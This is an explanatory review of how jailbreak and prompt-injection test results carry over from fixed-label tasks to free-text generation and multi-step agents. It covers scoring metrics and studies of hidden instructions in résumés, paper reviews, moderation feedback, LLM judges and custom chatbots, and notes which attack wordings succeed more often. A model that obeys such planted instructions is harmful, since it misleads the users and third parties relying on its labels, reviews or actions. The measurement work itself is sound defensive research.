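# How far jailbreak and prompt-injection findings carry over to open-ended generation and multi-step agents

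## What do jailbreak and prompt-injection tests measure?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, spam filters, document summarisers, and assistants that read a person's email or book their travel. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. Companies that build products with the models add their own instructions, called the system prompt. An attacker who controls some of the text that reaches the model can sometimes get round both the refusal training and the system prompt.

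Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests run many attacks and count how many work. Many of these tests use simple tasks with a short list of possible answers, because a program can score those immediately. People then use the results to judge systems that write long reports or move money between accounts, though it isn't obvious that the results carry over to those systems.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

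A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model do what its safety training or safeguards forbid. The attacker is normally the user, and the attack succeeds when the model produces the forbidden content. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) contrasts jailbreaks, many of which have no clear victim, with the attack it studies, in which a third party plants security flaws in the code that models write.

A prompt injection places instructions in the input to make a model do the attacker's task. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as a user of the application, perhaps to extract a confidential system prompt, and the company that runs the application is the victim. In an indirect injection, the instructions sit in outside data, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack direct if the primary user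 mounts it and indirect if a third party does, often harming the primary user. Indirect injections can also harm bystanders. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for web-browsing assistants, includes a case where text in a product review leads the assistant to post false safety warnings about the product, which hurts the seller.

Sources define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by third parties, which excludes direct injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) sorts attacks by permission: a direct injection conflicts with the developer's constraints, a jailbreak asks for something that no context permits, and an indirect injection comes from a source with no authority to instruct the model. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection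 by its mechanism, which is overriding a trusted instruction, so one text can be both. Under this definition, getting a translation tool to write computer code is an injection, even though it breaks only the application's rules and doesn't bypass safety training.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) draws the most useful distinction for measurement. A jailbreak gets the model to perform the task in the prompt, which it would otherwise refuse, while an injection replaces that task with another. A jailbreak test therefore involves one task, and once the model stops refusing, only the quality of its answer remains to be measured. An injection test involves two tasks, and a full account has to track both.

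### The parts of a test

The target task is the job the user or developer gave the model. Liu and colleagues split it into an instruction and data. In their hiring example, the instruction is to say whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming library, answering yes or no, and the data is the applicant's résumé. The injected task is the job the attacker wants done instead of, or along with, the target task. Here the applicant adds a line to the résumé telling the model to answer yes.

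In this scheme, an attack *A* mixes the attacker's instruction *s′* and data *x′* into the clean data *x*, producing compromised data *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*). The model receives the target instruction *s*, which the attacker cannot change, followed by the compromised data. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on *s*. For example, a line in a document asking the reader to send a report to some address is just content if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the model to carry out the document's instructions.

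Two further parts turn the model's behaviour into a score. The success criterion states which outcome counts, and the grader decides whether it occurred. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the graders behind five well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One compares strings of text, one uses an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), and one checks which software function the model called. The other two use a state check, a program that inspects what changed in the environment, such as whether an email was sent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, bank, travel agency and chat workspace, uses state checks because an injection that hijacks the model under test might also hijack an LLM judge.

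The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts counted as successful under a stated criterion. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding, among all the texts the attacker could insert, the one that maximises the probability that the grader returns "true" for the model's response. A test with a fixed list of attack texts covers only a tiny part of that range. Its ASR at best estimates the danger from the listed texts, and an adaptive attack, re-optimised against the particular model, task or defence, may succeed more often.

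The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the scoring criterion as well as the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores the same pairs of AgentDojo tasks in two ways. Strict scoring counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal is completed with the required details correct. Relaxed scoring also counts attempts with wrong or missing details, so its ASR for the same behaviour is always equal or higher.

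ASR does not measure whether the model completed the user's task. Utility under attack measures how well the model does that task when an attack is present. Debenedetti and colleagues define it strictly, as the share of cases in which the model solves the user's task correctly and with no adversarial side effects. Suppose that in 100 cases the model carries out the attacker's goal 20 times, completes the user's task without side effects 70 times, and does neither 10 times. The ASR is 20% and utility under attack is 70%. The 10 failures lower utility under attack but do not raise the ASR. Interpreting them also requires the model's score with no attack present, since it may fail at some tasks anyway.

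### Four changes of setting

In the simplest tests, the model outputs a discrete label, meaning one item from a short fixed list, such as spam or not spam, a score from 1 to 10, or a multiple-choice letter. Real use differs from these tests in four ways.

In open-ended generation, many different replies are acceptable, so there is no answer key for deciding whether an attack worked. The unit of measurement can also change. Liu and colleagues score classification tasks as right or wrong, but they score summaries by how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary, and an excellent summary can score far below 1 on that measure.

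The output may also be an action. A model with tools writes a structured request, for example to send an email, and other software executes it. The request must specify the right tool and details, and its effects can continue after the conversation ends.

Tests also differ in the number of steps they cover. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next action. Its trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. A test can involve tool use without a long trajectory. For example, InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues discuss, gives the model a single adversarial tool result and checks its next action. It doesn't test whether the model would have reached that point through its own planning.

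The last change is in the attacker's goal. Most tests check for a hijack that anyone reading the output would notice, such as an answer to a different question. An attacker may instead aim for quality degradation, which makes an output less accurate, complete or fair while it still looks like a normal answer to the target task. Chang and colleagues give the example of a $500 invoice containing an instruction to report the total as $50. The user gets the summary they asked for, but the total is wrong.

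Experiments seldom make these changes one at a time. Moving from a sentiment classifier to an email agent changes the output, the tools and the number of steps all at once, and usually the attack text and the grader too. If the attack success rate then drops, nobody can tell which change caused it.

Transfer between models differs from the four changes above, which keep the model and alter the task. In NIST's usage, an attack transfers when it works on models other than the one on which the attacker found it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested both kinds of generalisation. The attacks carried over to unseen tasks, but those optimised on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so evidence about one kind of generalisation is poor evidence about the other.

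### One review, three readers

In a hypothetical test, researchers take a customer's review complaining that a kettle leaks and add an instruction, hidden from shoppers, to treat the kettle as the best one available. They then give the review to three systems that run on the same model.

| System | Target task | The attack succeeds when | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | Label the review positive or negative | The output is "positive" | String comparison |
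| Summary writer | Give a balanced overview of all the kettle's reviews | The overview favours the kettle unduly, or omits the leak | A person or an LLM judge |
| Shopping agent | Buy a kettle that does not leak | The order record shows this kettle | State check |

A mediocre classifier with two possible outputs will sometimes write "positive" with no attack present, so its attack success rate (ASR) means little without that background error rate. The target and injected tasks also need different correct answers, because otherwise a hijacked reply could look identical to a normal one. When both tasks were the same kind of classification, Liu and colleagues therefore chose texts with different correct labels.

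An attack on the summary writer can succeed to different degrees. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a program, a product recommender that cannot buy anything but can still promote one product or discredit its rivals if a review contains instructions. The researcher has to decide how much praise is undue, and a stricter criterion for success gives a lower ASR from the same summaries. The cause of a favourable summary is also harder to establish. Search Engine Journal reported that when The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function, hidden instructions on a web page produced entirely positive assessments even when the page had negative reviews. Hidden fake reviews without instructions also swayed the result. A favourable summary may therefore mean that the model followed instructions, or only that it relied on false information, and a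 test has to include fake reviews without instructions to distinguish the two.

An attack on the shopping agent depends on more steps. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an agent that turns the user's request into a search, opens product pages, and buys an item if its page matches the request. The hidden instruction does nothing unless the agent opens the right page, which isn't guaranteed in a shop with many products. The agent must then still choose the kettle and complete the order. Researchers have to decide whether a run in which the agent never saw the review counts as a failed attack or as no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues largely avoid this problem by placing injections in data that the agent must read to complete the user's task, so their ASR measures how often attacks succeed once the agent has been exposed to them.

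Suppose the three rates came out at 60%, 40% and 10%. They would not show that the model is six times safer as a shopping agent than as a classifier, because they measure different things. The 60% is a share of single-word labels, some of which would have been wrong even without the attack. The 40% is a share of texts that a judge found slanted, and the 10% is a share of shopping trips that ended in the wrong purchase. The consequences also differ, since one wrong label among thousands may not matter, while a wrong purchase spends the user's money. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions from comparing attack success rates rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. They make this case with jailbreaks, where the rates at least tend to concern the same sort of outcome. The problem is greater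 here because a wrong label and a wrong purchase are different sorts of outcome.

### Two opposite expectations

Label results may overstate the danger. An attack on a label only has to change one word, while a real attack on an agent has to produce specific tool calls with correct details. Hofer and colleagues call this "a qualitatively different challenge from influencing a single output". If an attack needs three independent steps to succeed, and each has an 80% chance, the whole attack succeeds only about 51% of the time (0.8³). Diverting an agent is also easier than getting it to finish the attacker's job. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports that in WASP, a benchmark of web agents, attacks diverted agents in 17–86% of cases but achieved the full goal in at most 16%.

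Label results could instead understate the danger, because an attacker can succeed against a labeling task in only one way. A summary can mislead through a false claim, an omission or a change of emphasis, and an agent may encounter hostile text at many points in its work. If five separate routes each succeed one time in five, again independently, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. Open-ended output is also harder to check. A program that expects "spam" or "not spam" can reject any other reply, but Liu and colleagues found that this kind of check fails for summaries, where almost any text might be a valid answer.

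Both calculations assume independence, which real attacks probably lack, so neither is a forecast. A model that has accepted a hidden instruction at one step may well keep following it, which would make long attacks easier than the first calculation implies. A model that recognises hostile text may block all five routes together, in which case the second calculation overstates the attacker's chance of success. The two expectations can also both be right, about different changes of setting. Exact tool calls could make attacks harder while small losses of quality make them easier, and an experiment that changed both at once might find no difference.

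## What have tests with fixed labels shown?

In 2023 Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on tasks that end in a label and on tasks that end in free text. Their results are dated, because newer models have replaced all ten that they tested, which included GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. But the benchmark still shows how much a comparison between tasks can depend on the scoring.

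### Seven tasks in 49 pairs

In five of the seven tasks, the model chooses a label. It decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), whether a message is spam, whether a text is hateful, or whether a text is positive or negative. In the other two tasks, it writes text, either correcting grammar or producing a summary of at most ten words. The researchers used every task both as the target task and as the injected task, which gives 49 pairs. For each pair, they scored 100 random combinations of a target text and an injected text.

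The five attacks were all written by hand, and none was tuned to a particular model. The strongest, the Combined Attack, uses the techniques of three of the others together.

To score the attacks, they used three measures. As before, *s* and *x* are the target instruction and data, *s′* and *x′* are the attacker's, and *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*) is the compromised data. Write *f* for the model, *y* and *y′* for the correct answers to the target and injected tasks, + for joining two texts, and *M*[*a*, *b*] for the score that answer *a* gets when compared with *b* (*M′* for the injected task). Then:

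- Performance under no attack (PNA) = average of *M*[*f*(*s* + *x*), *y*]
- Attack success value (ASV) = average of *M′*[*f*(*s* + *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)), *y′*]
- Matching rate (MR) = average of *M′*[*f*(*s* + *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)), *f*(*s′* + *x′*)]

PNA is the model's score on a task when there is no attack. Liu and colleagues also measure it on the injected task, by giving the model *s′* and *x′* directly. ASV is the model's score on the injected task when that task arrives inside the target data. MR measures how closely the model's response under attack matches its response when given the same task directly, whether or not either is correct. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 messages correctly when asked directly. If an attack makes it give the same 100 labels, the ASV is 0.80 and the MR is 1.

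Averaged over all ten models and 49 pairs, the Combined Attack had an ASV of 0.62 and an MR of 0.78. On GPT-4, its ASV was 0.75, and even the simplest attack, which only appends the injected task to the data, reached 0.62. ASV tended to rise with model size (correlation 0.63). Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because larger models are better at following instructions, including injected ones.

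The target task made little difference to the ASV, which ranged only from 0.59 to 0.64. It was 0.62 when the target was summarisation, so a model asked to write free text was about as easy to divert as one asked to write a label. The injected task seemed to matter much more. Average ASV was highest for sentiment analysis, at 0.89, and lowest for summarisation, at 0.34.

### Why summarisation looked hard to inject

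Most of the gap comes from the scoring, although Liu and colleagues suggested that summarisation is harder to inject because it is a more challenging task. For sentiment, *M* is accuracy, so each answer scores 1 or 0. For summaries, *M* is Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. If the reference has eight words, the model's summary has ten, and they share four, the usual version of Rouge-1 gives the harmonic mean of 4/10 and 4/8, or about 0.44, whereas a correct sentiment label would score 1.

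Dividing the ASV for each injected task by the model's PNA on the same task gives a fairer comparison. This ratio is roughly the share of its normal performance that the model keeps when it does the task for an attacker. The table shows the ratio for three of the models, with the ASV averaged over the seven target tasks.

| Model | Injected task | PNA | ASV | ASV ÷ PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.93 | 99% |
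| GPT-4 | Summarisation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 99% |
| Vicuna-33b | Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Vicuna-33b | Summarisation | 0.26 | 0.27 | 104% |
| InternLM-7B | Sentiment analysis | 0.95 | 0.93 | 98% |
| InternLM-7B | Summarisation | 0.36 | 0.32 | 88% |

On GPT-4 the gap disappears. On Vicuna-33b summarisation becomes easier to inject, while on InternLM-7B it stays somewhat harder. Doing the same division for each of the ten models and averaging the results gives about 95% for both tasks. So the benchmark gives little reason to think that free text is inherently harder to inject, at least when the text is a ten-word summary.

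The division is imperfect because a response that never attempts the summary can still share a few words with the reference, which would inflate the attack's score. That effect looks small, however. When the target task was spam detection, Llama-2-7b scored only 0.04 on injected summarisation, against 0.27 when asked for a summary directly. The matching rate doesn't settle the question either. On GPT-4 it was 0.76–0.83 for summarisation and 0.93–0.97 for sentiment, but this gap may partly reflect wording, since a model can summarise the same text in different words each time, whereas a sentiment label has only two possible values.

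### Where the label is the decision

Some systems exist to produce a label. An attack that flips the label is itself the harm in those systems, so the question of whether results carry over from labels to free text does not arise.

Hiring is the best-documented case. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the hidden texts contained no explicit instruction, only material such as extra lists of skills. Adding such material is closer to planting false evidence than to injecting a task, so experiments with explicit instructions cover the rarer kind of manipulation. The study didn't measure how many attempts worked.

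In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) planted instructions in synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and measured how often four open-weight models obeyed them when deciding whether to shortlist each candidate. Compliance fell from about 96% to below 6% when the researchers set the résumé text apart from their own instructions and told the model not to obey it. However, Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying under a format that greatly reduced compliance in two other models.

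In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy tested a system at the job site Indeed that rates how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. They ran 1,200 experiments, combining ten attack texts with five OpenAI models and 24 prompt and defence set-ups. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten texts without any special protection. In this test a more advanced model was safer, the opposite of the 2023 pattern. The attack texts were fixed, so the result doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

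In content moderation, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, studied a workflow in which a model labels a post as hateful or normal, reads a reviewer's feedback, and then decides again. The attacker plays the reviewer and argues for the wrong label. This isn't a standard injection, since the system invites the feedback and nobody replaces the model's task, but the outcome is the same flipped label. The researchers balanced the two classes in their accuracy figures, so random guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, the most damaging attack on each model cut accuracy as follows:

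| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 22.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were almost equally accurate before the attack, so ordinary accuracy did not predict robustness. Most of the models were also easier to mislead about normal posts than about hateful ones. On a second dataset, the strongest attack overall removed an average of 69.7% of the four models' accuracy on normal posts, but only 23.1% on hateful ones. A malicious reviewer would therefore find it easier to get harmless posts taken down than to keep hateful posts up.

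LLM judges also produce a score that people use directly, for example to rank competing models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four attacks on such judges across four tasks, with a sample of 200 for each model, and found the judges susceptible. Attacks through the system prompt worked considerably better than attacks through the text being judged. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes work in which judges that score one answer at a time were significantly more vulnerable than judges that compare two, so a result about one kind of fixed output may not hold for another.

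In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), researchers tried existing attacks on Alibaba Cloud's commercial judging service, and the scores barely changed. A search tailored to the service then raised the overall score from about 4 to about 8 out of 10. This was a single example, but testing only the existing attacks would have made the service look robust.

These results require no extrapolation to another kind of output, but the damage a wrong label does still depends on who or what acts on it. Roy and colleagues note that a shortlist recommendation may go to a person for approval, while detailed ratings may feed an automatic selection rule. In the second case, the mistake may go unnoticed.

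### Matches that arise by chance

Models can give the label an attacker wants very often even without an attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used 1,000 model-written reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the attack could add less than five percentage points for those models. *Publish to Perish* (2025) had the same problem. In a small test on two papers, GPT-4o gave average ratings of 8.3 and 8 with no attack, so a high rating with hidden text present did not show that the attack had worked. The model also kept listing weaknesses despite hidden instructions not to.

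A less obvious case appears in Liu and colleagues' tables, where Llama-2-7b scored 0.50 on natural language inference when asked directly, no better than chance. As an injected task, inference had an ASV of about 0.50 and, for five of the seven target tasks, an MR of 1.00. A model that gave the same label every time would produce these figures. The perfect MR would then show that the model had switched tasks, but not that it had paid attention to the injected text. When the target task was also inference, the ASV was 0.53. The correct answers to the target and injected questions always differed in that pairing, so a model that ignored the injection and got half the target questions wrong would have scored about the same.

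Researchers can control for this by measuring what happens without the attack. Akdemir and Levy recomputed the clean labels for every experiment because the models' answers varied between runs, and they counted an attack as successful only if the share of 0 ratings fell significantly. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes tests on models that pick the most relevant document for a search. The researchers first ran the model on clean documents, then injected text only into a document it had not picked, so that a document it had already picked could not count as a success. Random variation can still inflate the success rate, because the model might pick that document on a second run even without the injected text. A second clean run would show how often this happens.

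Lu and colleagues ran a related control. After the first false objection, they sent the model either a second, different objection or a neutral request to reconsider. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 18% on average after the second objection and by 9–14% after the neutral request, so a request to reconsider was enough to cause much of the drop. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about 30% after the second objection and by at most 5.5% after the neutral request, so the new objection caused most of its drop.

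### Large and small shifts

A success rate counts a small change and a large one equally. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had models rank ten candidates for an IT support job, and recorded how often an injection improved a candidate's rank and by how many places. In one experiment, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. When a single candidate added a sentence of self-praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up in 59.2% of rounds if they had ten years' experience and in 41.0% if they had five. But the average gain was larger for the less experienced candidates, at 3.0 places compared with 1.5 for the more experienced ones, who had less room to rise. When the less experienced candidates did move up, they rose by at least seven places on average (3.04 ÷ 0.41).

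The average gain is also less sensitive to chance. If a model shuffled ten equal candidates at random, 45% of them would improve their rank between shuffles, but the average change would be zero. Both measures depend on how many candidates use the attack. In a pool of equally qualified candidates, both fell close to zero on DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of the candidates had injected text, because those candidates could not all rank first.

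A yes/no label can miss a change in a model's assessment. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3 assessed a résumé for a software engineering job. Its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes/no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. The researchers were changing the candidate's qualifications, not attacking the model, but an attack that moved the score as far could also have left the decision unchanged, and a yes/no test would have recorded that attack as a failure.

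Lu and colleagues measured the probability that two open-weight models gave to the correct label. Among posts that kept the correct label after an attack, this probability changed by more than 0.15 for 11.2% of normal posts and 6.5% of hateful posts. The flip rate therefore missed some of the effect in this test, but the probability changed little for most posts that kept the correct label.

### Whether the written reasons change too

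Many of these systems also write an explanation, which a label-only test ignores. Roy and colleagues checked the explanations in 2,191 comparisons, covering both instructions hidden in résumés and requests from unauthorised staff. In all 93 cases where the decision flipped to what the attacker wanted, the explanation had a new problem, such as falsely claiming that the candidate met a requirement. This is unsurprising, since a wrong decision under an unchanged rule can't easily have a sound justification. A new problem appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, which is more informative. The label was therefore a good guide to the rest of the output in this task, where the explanation follows a short checklist of qualifications.

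Models have more freedom when reviewing scientific papers, and the score can change without a matching change in the text. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), hidden instructions in 1,441 papers raised the average rating by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and the mix of topics among the strengths and weaknesses barely changed. But counting topics does not distinguish severe criticism from mild criticism on the same subject, so the reviews may have softened without affecting the count.

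Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the text of reviews more directly. They added hidden text to 50 rejected papers and gave them to four automated reviewing systems, three of which produce their own scores. Another model, GPT-4.1, then predicted a score from the written parts of each review. On human reviews, its predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.7 to 0.8, so the method is informative but imprecise.

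| Reviewing system | Average change in its own score | Average change in the score predicted from its text |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| AI Reviewer | +1.32 | +0.72 |
| AgentReview | +0.43 | +1.68 |
| LLM-Review | none given | +2.42 |

Scores from Multi-Layered Review, the researchers' own system, changed little on average, but individual scores swung widely, with a standard deviation of 1.85. The system detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers and mostly treated it as a serious ethical violation, which probably lowered those scores while others rose. AI Reviewer's scores changed more than its text, which Teo and colleagues suggest is partly because its reviews include a section on limitations that the hidden text did not target. AgentReview's written reviews became much more favourable, but its scores nearly always fall between 4 and 6, which leaves them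 little room to move. A test that recorded only the score would therefore have found AgentReview almost unaffected.

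## Do injections work better or worse on open-ended text?

When a reviewing system produces both a score and written text, an injection can change one much more than the other, partly because attacks on labels and attacks on free text succeed under different mathematical conditions.

### One comparison or many responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. If a program takes the more probable of two labels, an attack flips the label when

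P(attacker's label | attacked input) − P(correct label | attacked input) > 0.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, build an attack by searching for text that makes this difference as large as possible. Whether the attack changes the output depends heavily on the correct label's starting probability. With two possible labels, lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.55 leaves the output unchanged, while lowering it from 0.52 to 0.49 flips the label.

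Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested prompt injection on Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and only picks from a fixed list of actions. They turned each of 510 attack cases from InjecAgent into a choice among three actions, including the attacker's. The injected text raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). An attack tuned with access to Jev's probabilities and 24 more attempts succeeded in 18 cases.

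Most of the cases placed the injected text inside a longer tool result. In these, the tuned attack succeeded in all 12 cases where the original attack had left the attacker's action ahead of the safe one or less than about 0.1 behind it, but in only 1 of the 468 cases with a larger gap. All 13 successes involved the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch, so the pattern may not hold for other goals. Wu and Lim didn't run a text-writing model on the same cases, so their low rates don't show that a fixed list protects a system.

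Free text has no single rival output for the attacker to beat. If *S* is the set of all replies that meet the success criterion, then

P(success) = Σ P(*r* | attacked input), summed over every reply *r* in *S*.

Suppose 1,000 different wordings would satisfy the attacker, each with a probability of 0.0004. A model that samples its replies will produce one of them 40% of the time. If the attacker's label had a probability of 40%, a program that always picks the more probable of two labels would never output it. Some of this difference comes from how the program picks an output, because a program that sampled its labels would output the attacker's label 40% of the time too.

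Free text can also be easier to attack because a reply can do what the attacker wants and still complete the user's task. A summary of kettle reviews can cover everything the user wanted and then advertise another product. If a classifier may output only one word, the attacker's label has to replace the correct one.

On the other hand, the attacker's task may take many sentences, and the model can abandon it at any of them, much as an attack on an agent can fail at any step. This lowers the success rate less than it might, because a model that has started writing the attacker's text is more likely to continue it. Some attackers also need the added text to fit its surroundings, which rules out most of the replies in *S*.

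Maloyan and colleagues provide weak evidence that injections work worse on open-ended text. They attacked two small models that compared pairs of answers and justified their verdicts. Attacks tuned to change the verdict flipped it in 31–32% of cases, compared with 15–17% for attacks tuned mainly to make the justification more favourable and 1.2–1.5% for random text of the same length. But they counted only verdict flips, so the attacks on the justification may often have changed it without this showing up in the results.

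A looser success criterion counts more replies as successes, including some that the model would have written without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures how often a model meets the attacker's criterion with no injection. On a paper-review task, one model did so 3% of the time, compared with 100% under each of six attacks.

### Real applications and classic tasks

In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the seven classic tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark with 30 real applications, sampled from a collection of more than 200 system prompts for GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build on ChatGPT. The study reports 143,745 queries, which matches the number of combinations of its 37 target tasks, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions.

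Model providers' usage policies permitted 86 of the injected tasks and forbade 99. The forbidden tasks ranged from violence and fraud to fairly mild requests, such as advice on running a music festival with no experience. The attack instructions are the wording around the injected task. Five were simple and came from Liu and colleagues, and the other 16 were complex. Of the complex instructions, 15 were handwritten, many with role-play or emotional appeals, and one was optimised by a computer search.

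GPT-4o-mini judged each reply. An attack succeeded if the reply was relevant to the injected task and wasn't a refusal. The judge was right on 92 of 100 test examples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded on average 32.04% of the time against the applications and 11.86% against the classic tasks. Attacks on the most vulnerable application succeeded 65.95% of the time. Permitted injected tasks succeeded 48.44% of the time and forbidden ones 13.29%. Simple attack instructions succeeded 39.71% of the time and complex ones 24.63%. The table breaks down these averages, and each cell gives the rate for applications first, then the rate for classic tasks.

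| Injected task | Attack instruction | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Simple | 71.5% / 33.7% | 73.6% / 58.8% | 41.9% / 18.0% |
| Permitted | Complex | 46.4% / 14.8% | 53.3% / 31.5% | 28.4% / 7.8% |
| Forbidden | Simple | 20.1% / 10.5% | 19.0% / 14.0% | 13.0% / 4.3% |
| Forbidden | Complex | 12.6% / 3.8% | 13.1% / 7.5% | 8.0% / 2.8% |

The applications were more vulnerable than the classic tasks in all 12 comparisons. For permitted tasks with simple wording, injections succeeded more than twice as often on applications as on classic tasks with Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, but only a quarter more often with Mixtral.

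Cui and colleagues think simple instructions do better because they resemble ordinary user input, while safety training has taught models to recognise complex ones. The scoring may also contribute, because some of the complex instructions mainly tell the model to open its reply with the text of the injected task, and the judge's rules count merely repeating the task as a failed injection. The optimised instruction ranked only 10th of 21 on Llama 3, even though the researchers had tuned it on that model. They did so without access to the application's system prompt, so this rank is weak evidence of what a fully adaptive attack could do.

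In an appendix, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the study. Attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time against applications and 6.62% of the time against classic tasks. The success rate was 43.14% when the injected task was permitted and 10.26% when it was forbidden. It was 32.05% for simple instructions and 21.74% for complex ones. GPT-5-mini's overall rate of 24.20% was higher than the older GPT-4o-mini's 16.64%, mainly because GPT-5-mini carried out permitted injected tasks more often.

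### What might explain the gap

Cui and colleagues' explanation is that many real applications have no specific topic or predictable result, so an injected request can pass for a second request from the user. The most vulnerable application they tested on Llama 3 was a virtual-girlfriend chatbot, where attacks succeeded 63.24% of the time. When an injection asked it to analyze electric car sales, the chatbot dropped its persona and did so. Llama 3 ignored the same injection when its job was to detect spam, a task on which attacks succeeded only 5.95% of the time. An application that converts programming commands into a fixed format also had a low attack success rate, which suggests that a narrow job protects even a real-world application with a developer's own prompt.

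If the question about car sales had come from the user, the chatbot would have been right to answer it. The high rate therefore partly measures how readily a general chatbot answers a second question when it can't tell who asked it.

The forbidden tasks that worked best on GPT-5-mini fit the idea that a model can carry out an injected task alongside the target task. Three of the top five were separate questions, for example about claiming unemployment benefit on a parent's behalf. With simple instructions, these succeeded in 67–77% of attempts against applications but only 3–20% against classic tasks. The gap was much smaller for the other two, which asked the model to add something to its reply, such as a teaser for a nonexistent revelation. These succeeded in 55–64% of attempts against applications and 40–57% against classic tasks, and one of them did slightly better against the classic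 tasks. The researchers listed only these five tasks, chosen for their highest overall success rates, and each classic-task figure comes from 35 attempts.

Cui and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 for the reason applications are more vulnerable. They used Attention Tracker, which computes a "focus score" from 0 to 1 for how much of the model's attention goes to the original instruction and how much to the input. With no attack, the average score was 0.693 for applications and 0.631 for classic tasks. Under attack, the two became almost equal. For example, they were 0.466 and 0.474 for permitted tasks with simple instructions. Cui and colleagues conclude that attacks shift attention more in applications than in classic tasks, which would explain the difference in vulnerability.

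The scores for attack instructions don't fit that account. Complex instructions lowered the focus score to 0.36–0.38 and simple ones only to 0.47–0.51, yet the complex ones succeeded less often, so a low score can't be enough to make an attack work. The nearly equal scores under attack also can't explain why success rates differ almost threefold, unless the size of the drop matters more than the final score. The analysis does match the results on one point, since permitted tasks drew more attention away from the original instruction than forbidden ones.

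### Why Liu and colleagues found almost no difference

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, average attack success hardly varied with the target task. That result compares the seven classic tasks with one another, while Cui and colleagues' main result compares those seven with real applications, so both could be true. But the two studies conflict on how vulnerable the classic tasks are. Liu and colleagues' strongest attack had an average success of 0.62 across their ten models. In the most similar part of Cui and colleagues' newer study, which used permitted injected tasks and simple instructions, attacks on the classic tasks reached 58.8% success on Mixtral but only 33.7% on Llama 3 and 18.0% on GPT-4o-mini.

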